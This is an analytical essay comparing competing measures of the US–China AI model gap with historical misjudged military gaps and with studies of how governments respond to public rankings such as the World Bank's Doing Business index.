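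By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The reasons include American limits on chip exports, immature Chinese chips, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Whether a nine-month gap would be a setback depends on the starting point, since it is much longer than Zhang's two to three months but only one month longer than the gap CAISI measured in the spring.

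### What each measure can answer

The figures disagree less once each is attached to the question it can answer.

| Measure | Figure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's text board | 39 points, or 56% of votes (November 2026) | Whose answers do visitors prefer in everyday chat? |
| LiveBench scores, used by Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% (September 2026) | How much better does the leader do on this set of questions? |
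| CAISI's ability score | 14 times the odds, about 8 months (April 2026) | How much better is the leader on a mixture that includes private and difficult tasks? |
| Joint American and British tests | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 (July 2026) | Can a particular model carry out a cyberattack? |
| Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average since 2023 | How long do Chinese developers usually take to match an American release? |
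| SuperCLUE | 8.19% (2024) | How well do models perform in Chinese? |
| OpenRouter's usage data | 11.9 to 1 among nine models (November 2026) | Which models do developers on that service use most? |

A business choosing a chatbot for customers would learn most from Arena and its own trials. An official worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking tests and ignore the chat ranking. A lag in months is more useful than a percentage to a government that wants to know how long an advantage would last, because it estimates how soon a rival may have the same ability. But the lag is based on past performance, so a government that relies on it assumes the follower will keep its usual pace.

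None of the measures establishes whether China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap shrank all year, while Arena's shrank until August and then tripled. CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell by two months between April and June, but CAISI changed its benchmarks in between. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models are too uncertain to resolve the question. A convincing answer would require giving the same difficult, private tests to every new model from both countries over several years, and neither government has published results from such a series of tests.

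## Earlier military gaps that governments misjudged

Governments have often acted before anyone could measure a rival's strength properly. Britain in 1909, and the United States in 1956 and again after 1957, spent heavily to counter leads that their rivals did not have and were not about to gain. Each time, people argued in public over a count of weapons. The alarm may have come from the count itself or from the weapons that nobody could count.

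### The naval scare of 1909

The British public could follow a simple score, the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a popular reference book, also ranked the world's navies. According to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015), it placed Britain first in both 1906 and 1913, while Germany rose from fifth to second.

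The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, forecast the size of the German fleet from Germany's published building schedule. It expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain. In late 1908, it learned that German shipyards already had orders for ships they were not due to begin until April 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* explains how this raised the forecast. Germany was ordering four dreadnoughts a year. If the yards finished one year's ships early, Germany would have 17 by the spring of 1912, and if they also finished the next year's early, it would have 21.

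Germany actually had 10, so even the forecast from its published schedule had been too high.

Yet the secret reports were mostly true. The British naval attaché in Berlin heard that the yards were collecting materials early. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, walked out on the ice in front of a shipyard in Danzig and saw that work on a battleship had begun ahead of schedule. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz admitted that the German navy had promised two contracts the previous autumn. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after April 1909. A former attaché later recalled giving the Admiralty a similarly harmless explanation in August 1908, that the yards needed work during a depression.

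The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be ready early. Its head of intelligence thought that Germany might complete them in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. British visitors had seen the modern yards and the huge Krupp gun works, but knew much less about the late armour deliveries and hasty design changes that slowed construction.

The Admiralty pressed its case in the cabinet, while the opposition and much of the public demanded eight new dreadnoughts with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill led the ministers who wanted to spend less, and Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". The government eventually built four extra "contingency" ships, and the cost of the larger navy was one reason for Lloyd George's tax-raising "people's budget".

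Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exploited the scare to get more money. Seligmann argues that its leaders believed their evidence, since their private letters agree with what they told the cabinet. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, had a reputation for cutting spending and put his career at risk by asking for more. The argument is convincing, though the Admiralty's sources had their own interests. The Admiralty distrusted the arms manufacturer H. H. Mulliner because he would profit from new orders, but it relied on Dawson, whose company would profit too.

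Public information had caused much less trouble than the secret reports. In Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, McKenna says that the Admiralty had known about the expansion of Krupp and the shipyards since the winter of 1907–08, but had seen no sign then that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule. The panic began when British officials stopped trusting the published schedule.

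The scare damaged relations between Britain and Germany. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Germans feared an imminent British attack, while the British suspected Germany of building ships in secret. Britain did not need the four extra ships to stay ahead. By Echevarria's figures, it ended the race with 29 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17, so it would still have had at least 25 without them.

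### The bomber gap

At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet Union displayed the Bison, a jet bomber that seemed comparable to the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same 10 aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of an air force's planes are always under repair, analysts concluded there could be 40. Those 10 were probably the only Bisons that existed. In a different account from Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on weapons policy, 10 bombers of two types passed six times, and observers counted 60.

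The air show made American forecasts less accurate. In 1954, intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they predicted 700 heavy bombers, made up of 400 Bison jets and 300 propeller-driven Bears, though they warned in the same estimate that they lacked the evidence to forecast the size of the force with any confidence. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service, which together came to less than a third of the predicted total.

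Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, publicized the issue. His subcommittee heard 100 witnesses in 1956, and its published record ran to 1,863 pages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*. The subcommittee concluded that the Soviet Union had more bombers of the B-52 class than the United States did. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, asked for another $3.8 billion, although the government had recently raised B-52 production, The Press (1956) reported.

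Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, called the Senate's effort to increase the Air Force budget "phony" and said that the Soviet Bison bomber was vastly inferior to the B-52. In June 1956, Democrats wanted to add $1.16 billion and Republicans offered $500 million, according to the newspaper report *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. Huntington writes that Congress added about $900 million, which was 2.6 percent of the $34.9 billion defence budget President Eisenhower had requested.

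Better evidence arrived within weeks. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. The White House could then refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. But the flights were secret, so the government could not publish the photographs, and the argument continued. By 1958, according to the CIA's history, intelligence forecasts had fallen close to the real numbers.

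### The missile gap

By then the argument had moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union to the United States. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test in August 1957. That December, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

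Later forecasts counted launchers, because a missile was of little immediate use without one. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a formerly secret study that compares the forecasts with the number of launchers analysts eventually confirmed. The table adds figures from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a September 1961 intelligence estimate that the State Department later published.

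| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 (missiles) | – |
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| Later in 1960, Air Force | about 200 | – |
| Later in 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | – |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
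| Confirmed later | 4 | 91 |

The 1960 forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have the following year were 12 to 50 times too high. U.S. intelligence agencies had very little evidence. They could follow Soviet test flights but couldn't see most of the country, so they worked partly from what Soviet factories might be able to produce. In the February 1960 estimate, they assumed that one factory was making missiles for the low figures and two for the high figures.

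Some evidence pointed to a much smaller force. A panel of American missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by the middle of 1959, but there had been only 25 when the panel met that August. CIA analysts calculated that a large program might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of such an effort. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the already known test range.

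Analysts could explain this away because the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. They decided that finding no launch sites did not show that there were none. The logic was reasonable, but it meant that unsuccessful searches could not lower the forecast until they had covered most of the likely areas.

The agencies would have preferred not to give numbers. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was too fragmentary to support them. But military planners needed figures, and the threat seemed too serious for the agencies to refuse.

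These estimates were secret, but politicians and officials used their conclusions in public. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, explaining that intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senators accused the government of changing the method to get a more favourable result.

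The Air Force promoted the highest long-term figures and had the support of several senators, including Symington and John F. Kennedy. Symington complained in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that the CIA "vastly understates Soviet testing". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped these critics by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

Corona, the first American spy satellite program, flew its first successful mission in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. More missions followed, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launch sites were most likely. With this evidence, they cut their estimate of Soviet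 long-range missile launchers to 10–25, and their new forecast for 1963 proved correct.

By 1961, the United States had deployed more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and had probably been ahead since 1959. It had started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957, so the cost of the mistaken estimates is hard to separate from what the country would have spent anyway. The United States kept adding ICBMs for several years after the count was corrected in 1961.

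### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, between the first Soviet ICBM test and the forecast of 500 missiles, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This was a race of quality, and the Soviet Union had clearly come first. The United States responded with weapons, new science and engineering programs, and financial help for students.

Huntington expected governments to stir up the public only in arms races over numbers of weapons, to win support for a growing burden. With Sputnik, a single satellite alarmed Americans first, and their alarm then helped to justify the spending. A visible first can therefore arouse the public without a long build-up, which is a serious exception to his account of arms races over quality.

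It does less to weaken Huntington's claim that races in numbers are more likely to end in war. Jennings found in opinion polls that Americans' fear of war mostly declined after the Korean War. The argument over Sputnik also quickly turned to numbers. Barely two months after the launch, intelligence analysts were predicting 500 missiles. This supports Huntington's view that states in any arms race think in terms of relative quantities, even when a new invention starts the argument.

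Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but it was poor evidence of how many missiles the country would deploy. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable in tests but so cumbersome that Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American observers could see the successful flights but didn't know about that decision. They also compared Soviet successes with widely reported American failures, while many Soviet failures stayed secret.

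### Too much visibility or too little

Public comparisons contributed to these overreactions. The two-power standard made it easy for British voters to see a few German ships as a threat, and the air show led forecasters to replace a roughly correct forecast of Soviet jet bombers with one at least four times too high.

A public standard can also encourage a race even when it is accurate. Britain formally announced the two-power standard in 1889, hoping to discourage other navies from competing. Echevarria writes that France and Russia instead raised their naval spending in direct response, and Britain added three battleships to the ten it had planned. In Echevarria's view, the announcement also made a large navy more prestigious and so more attractive to other countries. But France and Russia had reasons to fear a stronger British fleet even without an announced standard.

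Poor visibility explains the false gaps better. British and American observers were mostly right about what they could see, such as the early shipbuilding contracts and the successful missile tests. They misjudged how fast the yards would work, how many bombers existed beyond those at the air show, and what lay in the parts of the Soviet Union they had not photographed. A partial view can be more misleading than none when a rival influences what observers see. The Soviet Union did this by flying its bombers past repeatedly and boasting about missiles that it kept hidden.

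Better counting later corrected the estimates, most clearly in 1961, when satellite photographs ended the fear of a missile gap within months. This suggests that seeing the rival's forces was not the main cause of the fear. The photographs came too late to prevent most of the early spending, and the American build-up continued after them, which suggests that fear of being behind was not its only cause.

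The armed services' interests complicate this explanation. Self-interest can explain why their forecasts differed, but not why all of them were far too high. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, and in 1960 its forecast for the following year was four times that of the Army and Navy, although the agencies shared their evidence. It still gave the highest figure after the satellites had found so few launch sites. But the Army and Navy had reason to play down a threat that would send money to the Air Force, and their forecast was still 12 times too high. In February 1960, the other agencies had accepted a range that included the Air Force's figure for 1961.

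Interests probably mattered more when people decided which estimate to believe. Huntington observed that politicians and government agencies tend to trust intelligence that supports policies they already favour. This was also true of those who turned out to be right. Wilson and Lloyd George both wanted to limit spending. The feared fleet never appeared, but Lloyd George was wrong to dismiss the reports of early German contracts as gossip.

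### Launchers and test scores

The military counts also depended on a choice of what to count. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States, but American intelligence estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Once officials agreed to count ICBM launchers, though, photographs could show that there were 4 rather than 140. There is no equivalent check for whether Chinese AI models are 3 percent or eight months behind American ones, because the answer depends on the test. Access to unreleased models would reduce the uncertainty, but people who wanted to find a large or small gap could still choose a test that showed one.

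## How governments use AI rankings

Governments responded to public rankings long before AI leaderboards existed. Political scientists use the term "global performance indicators" for scores that organizations publish to compare countries on things like corruption or press freedom. According to *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, public and regular ratings are especially good at getting attention from senior officials and people outside government. Studies of two such indicators, on human trafficking and business regulation, give some idea of when a rank changes what a state does.

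### A rating that changed laws

The US State Department has rated other countries' efforts against human trafficking since 2001, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 to test whether the report led countries to make trafficking a crime. They estimated that, among countries without such a law, those in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one in a given year as those outside it.

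| Rating | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Countries with the worst ratings reacted most. Tier 1 countries also seem to have acted more than Tier 2 countries, perhaps to protect their good standing. Garcia and colleagues found a similar pattern in how individuals treat close rivals. Falling to the watch list or below for the first time had about doubled a country's chance of passing a law by the third year. When the United States took Pakistan off the watch list, the country's interior ministry announced that this had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

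Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had criticized countries that were about to act anyway. Countries with poor ratings tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made a new law less likely. From 2004, a poor rating could also lose a country American aid, but this rarely happened, and the amount of aid a country received had little effect on whether it passed a law. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics can't prove cause and effect. They also measured whether countries passed laws, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it.

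### The World Bank's business ranking

The Ease of Doing Business index was more like an AI leaderboard, because it ranked every country it covered. The World Bank, which lends money for development, began publishing data on business regulations in 2002 and added the ranking in 2006. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested this idea in several ways in *The Power of Ranking*.

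They first checked whether reforms sped up in 2006, using four measures of how hard it is to start a business. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a break in two. The number of procedures fell by about 2 percent and the cost by about 5 percent, and their model implies that these effects would eventually grow to about 9 and 15 percent. Neither result quite meets the usual standard of statistical significance. But the test was hard to pass, because the Bank had introduced its data and ratings gradually and countries could already compare themselves before 2006.

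There is much clearer evidence that governments were trying to raise their position in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said in 2006 that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. Russia set out to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms.

Between 2007 and 2014, countries with these committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while countries without them made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. This does not prove that the ranking caused the reforms, because governments that already wanted to reform may have been more likely to set up a committee. But countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms that would improve their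 rank.

Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test. The index mostly measured written rules, and a study they cite found that these often differed from what businesses experienced. Firms in some countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. A government could therefore improve its rank without making it much easier to do business, just as an AI developer can raise a benchmark score without making a more useful model.

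The researchers also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a rank from the effect of the conditions it is supposed to measure. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same figures for an unnamed country's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third received no rank. All three groups then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

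The group that saw the rank of 30 gave answers about 1.1 points higher than the group that saw 130. The group without a rank was about 1 point above the group that saw 130, though this difference was marginal after the researchers adjusted for the investors' backgrounds. A rank of 30 made no clear difference compared with no rank, so in this experiment the bad rank lowered answers more than the good rank raised them. If voters and officials respond to AI rankings in the same way, news of falling behind should influence them more than news of being ahead.

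Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, set out to raise the country from 130th to 50th in the Bank's ranking, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. India cut the time it took to register a business from 27 days to 1 and began to rank its own states against each other. It later climbed 30 places and entered the top 100. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but the index influenced which reforms the government made.

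In a separate experiment, members of the Indian public were told that India ranked 130th and were given different ranks for China. Those who saw a high rank for China considered India's rank more important and gave higher priority to a better business climate. A rival's rank can therefore affect what the public wants, even when their own country's rank stays the same.

### How China's rank returned to 78

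The World Bank stopped publishing the index in 2021 after the law firm WilmerHale investigated changes to its data. According to the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the Bank's staff had finished the 2018 edition in October 2017 with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was also negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital.

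Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the staff added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons and asked for another solution. The staff eventually changed three data points where they thought they could justify a different judgment, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th.

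The investigators also found that in 2019 the staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. They did not accuse Chinese or other government officials of misconduct. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The World Bank (2021) announced the end of the index on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital. Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events justified earlier warnings about how easy the rankings were to manipulate.

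A change of less than one point in China's score moved it seven places, because many countries had similar scores. Scores at the top of Arena's leaderboard are also close together. The World Bank ranked the countries that owned and funded it, a conflict of interest much like Arena's.

### What governments can change

A government could improve its trafficking rating or business rank by changing its own laws, but it can't do this with an AI leaderboard because companies make the models. It can pay for data centres and research, buy AI systems, or change the rules that companies follow, but most of these take months or years to affect a model's score, and by then the leader has usually changed several times.

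Governments are likely to mention an AI ranking long before they can act on it, so a speech that cites one is weak evidence that the ranking changed a policy. The order of events is better evidence. If officials decided on a policy before the ranking appeared, they can only have used the ranking to defend it. If they decided afterward, the ranking may have contributed, but they might have chosen the same policy without it.

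### The DeepSeek shock

The American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 is the best-known case of a government responding to a rival's AI model. On 27 January, shares in the chip company Nvidia fell by almost 17 percent, reducing its value by nearly $600 billion. Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune that investors were reacting to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which seemed to rival the best American ones although DeepSeek had trained them at a fraction of the cost. Economy Middle East reported that this was the largest one-day loss in value for any company.

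The ranking that changed that day was the download chart in Apple's American store, where DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app. R1 had been public for a week, so investors had already had time to react to its benchmark scores. Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek said it had spent less than $6 million on training, though Meyer (2025) notes in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Investors feared that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The benchmark scores still mattered, because a cheap model that performed badly would not have worried investors.

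President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they needed to concentrate on winning. He also said the news "could be a positive" because American companies might reach the same results for less money, according to NDTV's *A wake up call for US, says Donald Trump on China's DeepSeek*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race would be very competitive and proved that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's AI safety rules, which supposedly held back American companies while China had no similar restrictions. Meyer points out, however, that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

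In the week before the crash, Trump had repealed Biden's rules and announced Stargate, a privately funded plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, so the crash can't have caused either decision. Sacks was using DeepSeek's success to defend the repeal after it had happened.

The shock may have affected later decisions. Ed Mills, an analyst quoted by Meyer, expected it to increase federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. But the administration already wanted American companies to build faster, so any extra effect is hard to identify. Trump had ordered the administration's main strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, on 23 January, four days before the crash. His order already made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy.

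In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026), a researcher at an Indian think tank, writes that the plan describes AI as a geopolitical race and stresses the need for a stronger system for evaluating AI. Deshmukh also argues that benchmark results increasingly influence national strategies. That is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a government that changed its strategy because of a benchmark.

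### CAISI's results and the politicians who cite them

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. In a NIST press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the AI Action Plan for the evaluation and summed up the result as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The policy led to the comparison, and the department then presented the result as support for the policy.

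Lutnick's summary was broader than the evidence. It treated DeepSeek as a measure of all Chinese AI, but CAISI had compared American models only with DeepSeek's, and Alibaba and other Chinese companies also had strong models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1, but not the newer V3.2, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out. That was a smaller problem, because DeepSeek had released V3.2 only a day before CAISI published its results, so CAISI could hardly have included it.

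Lutnick also said DeepSeek's weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A low programming score is a reason not to use a model for programming, but it does not make the model dangerous. CAISI reported separate problems with security and censorship, which support Lutnick's warning much better. A country might have more reason to worry about depending on a foreign model that was better than its own, because the dependence would be harder to end.

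The evaluation has had some influence in Congress, where Senator Ted Budd cited it in a June 2026 letter, *CAISI Letter*. The letter argued that the ability of government and industry to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical. Copies went to officials including the treasury and commerce secretaries and the director of the National Security Agency. The letter used a comparison of AI models to support a request for more testing, which could lead to better comparisons. It is unclear from the letter whether CAISI's results persuaded Budd or only gave him a useful example.

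Rankings also reach Congress through expert witnesses. In April 2026, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The title implied that America was ahead and that China could take its lead away. One witness, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, showed the committee a chart from Artificial Analysis and said that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

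Chan (2026) then warned against judging the competition by models alone. American companies had a clear lead on most benchmarks and far more money for computing, but Chinese policymakers were running several races, including ones to make AI cheaper, spread it through the economy and build it into machines. Chan recommended that Congress put most of its effort into strengthening American AI. Chan used the ranking more carefully than Lutnick did, giving it to the committee as a starting point and also basing the advice on evidence about chips, investment and adoption.

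### Guardrails and the lead over China

The gap with China has also entered the debate about whether to slow AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" and worried about giving up the American lead, though he accepted a need for some regulation.

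By November, Trump's position had softened. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In September, he had used the US lead as a general reason for caution about rules. The November condition gives measures of the gap a possible role in policy, because officials could in principle accept or reject a particular rule depending on how much it would reduce the lead.

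Governments would first have to choose a measure of the lead. Suppose a rule requires American companies to test each new model for two extra months before release, while Chinese companies face no such delay. If the United States is eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in the spring, the rule leaves a public lead of six months. If the lead is only two to three months, as the Chinese expert Zhang Yaqin believes, little or nothing remains. Supporters and opponents of the rule could each cite a published estimate.

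Even that calculation could be misleading. American companies could keep using a new model for research while they tested it, so the public ranking would overstate the ground they had lost. If a rule limited training, the rankings would understate the loss at first, because the full effect on capability might not appear in them for months.

### China's rankings and China's plans

Chinese state media also use rankings, often foreign ones. In October 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the gap with the United States had fallen to around 3 percent. It relied on Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford HAI, Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, all from outside China. Foreign praise probably convinces the newspaper's international readers more than praise from a Chinese institute would. It may also help Chinese companies find customers, since the article quoted Bloomberg Intelligence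 analyst Robert Lea as saying the progress could increase their global market share.

The article chose its measures selectively. It repeated Stanford HAI's statement that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but not Epoch AI's finding that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. It also left out the American and British hacking tests of July, in which Kimi K3 had finished far behind. But it did include a caution from Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who told the newspaper that China still had to catch up in advanced chips, basic AI design and original breakthroughs.

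A newspaper article is weak evidence of how the Chinese government makes decisions. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work. Using AI more widely, including in robots, would not raise China's place on a ranking of chatbots. A 2017 national plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative promote AI in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. AI-driven robots are a priority of the latest five-year plan and of a new $138 billion investment fund. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

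China's drive to make its own chips does not depend on leaderboards either. Chan attributes its acceleration mainly to American export controls. The 2017 plan came six years before Arena opened. Rankings of AI models therefore probably do not set the direction of Chinese policy, though they could still affect how much money the government gives particular companies.

The Chinese government cares about its international standing. Its officials spent months lobbying the World Bank over a business ranking, and its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a government can want to lead without accepting a chatbot leaderboard as the measure of who is ahead. Chan's account describes the policymakers better than some of the companies, since DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building artificial general intelligence.

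### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea uses evaluation scores to help decide which AI developers to support. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The government provided support such as computing power and data, and planned to eliminate teams after regular evaluations until only a few remained. It wanted the models to perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones.

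That target is close to one of Huntington's ratio-goals, since it depends on what foreign companies achieve. Whoever chooses the tests largely decides how hard it is to meet. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was 94 percent of GPT-5.5's on the science test GPQA-Diamond, but only 56 percent of it on the programming test PortBench. The model would nearly meet South Korea's 95 percent target on the first test and fall far short on the second.

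The ministry eliminated two teams in January 2026, after a first round that combined benchmark results with expert and user opinions. NC AI's score was too low. Naver Cloud's score was high enough, but the ministry decided that the company's model did not meet the originality requirement because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

NC AI lost its government support because its evaluation score was too low, while a rule about national independence overrode Naver's score. The contest is the clearest example of a government acting on a ranking, but the government designed the evaluation itself and decided in advance how it would use the results. Public leaderboards that companies run for their own purposes have no such link to public money.

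### Close behind and far behind

American officials have drawn similar conclusions from very different descriptions of the gap.

| Date | Official | View of the gap | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Donald Trump | DeepSeek's release is a "wake-up call" | American companies should concentrate on winning |
| January 2025 | David Sacks | The race will be very competitive | Repealing Biden's AI safety rules was right |
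| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | The administration's plan works, and relying on foreign AI is dangerous |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | The United States is ahead | The country should not risk its lead |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump | Rules could leave the country far behind | Guardrails are acceptable if they do not |

Officials said that the United States had to compete harder when a Chinese model was close behind, but when DeepSeek was far behind, Lutnick said the result showed that American policy was working. Officials used both a small gap and a large one to support the same policy, which is strong evidence that they mostly used rankings to argue for what they already wanted.

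The officials were not necessarily wrong, since someone who believes that leading in AI is vital can consistently want to compete hard whether the lead is large or small. But the argument then depends on the value of leading, and a new score adds little to it. The score would matter only if officials said in advance what size of lead would allow them to slow down.

Officials and journalists also let one model or company stand for a whole country. Lutnick did this with DeepSeek's models, and China Daily did it with the best Chinese score on a single index. A country's best model is little evidence of how many companies can make a similar one, or whether other organizations can afford to use it. China Daily reported in October that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had models similar in ability to DeepSeek's. If so, Chinese AI would depend much less on DeepSeek.

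People can also treat scores for everyday chat as a sign of economic or military strength. Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent figure came from Arena's chat ranking, but China Daily presented it as the gap between the two countries' best models. Investment figures show a much larger gap. Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent approximately $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan's testimony. That is more than four times as much, though spending doesn't measure what a company achieves. Military strength depends on other factors, such as how well a country's forces use AI, which no public ranking of models measures.

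Officials who want a favourable figure have many to choose from, partly because developers report different tests. Deshmukh reports that 63 percent of the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models are used by only one developer. An official who quotes a company's announcement may therefore be repeating a comparison that the company designed to make itself look good.

### Race talk before the leaderboards

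People described AI as a race between countries before Arena opened in 2023, so leaderboards can't have started the idea. In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race was under way, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make states more suspicious of each other.

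Officials also see intelligence reports, trade figures and company investments, which may matter far more to them than a public ranking. Because some of this evidence is secret, a policy change that follows a new ranking may have a cause the public can't see. Officials may also cite a ranking in public because they can't reveal the evidence that persuaded them. Secret evidence is not always better, though, as the American forecasts of Soviet missiles showed.

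This is a good case against the claim that leaderboards created the rivalry between the United States and China, but a weaker one against the claim that leaderboards influence when officials pay attention and which policies those officials can easily defend. India's prime minister wanted economic reform anyway, but the World Bank's index affected which rules the government changed. An AI ranking could similarly draw money toward general chatbots when a country might gain more from better robots or safer models.

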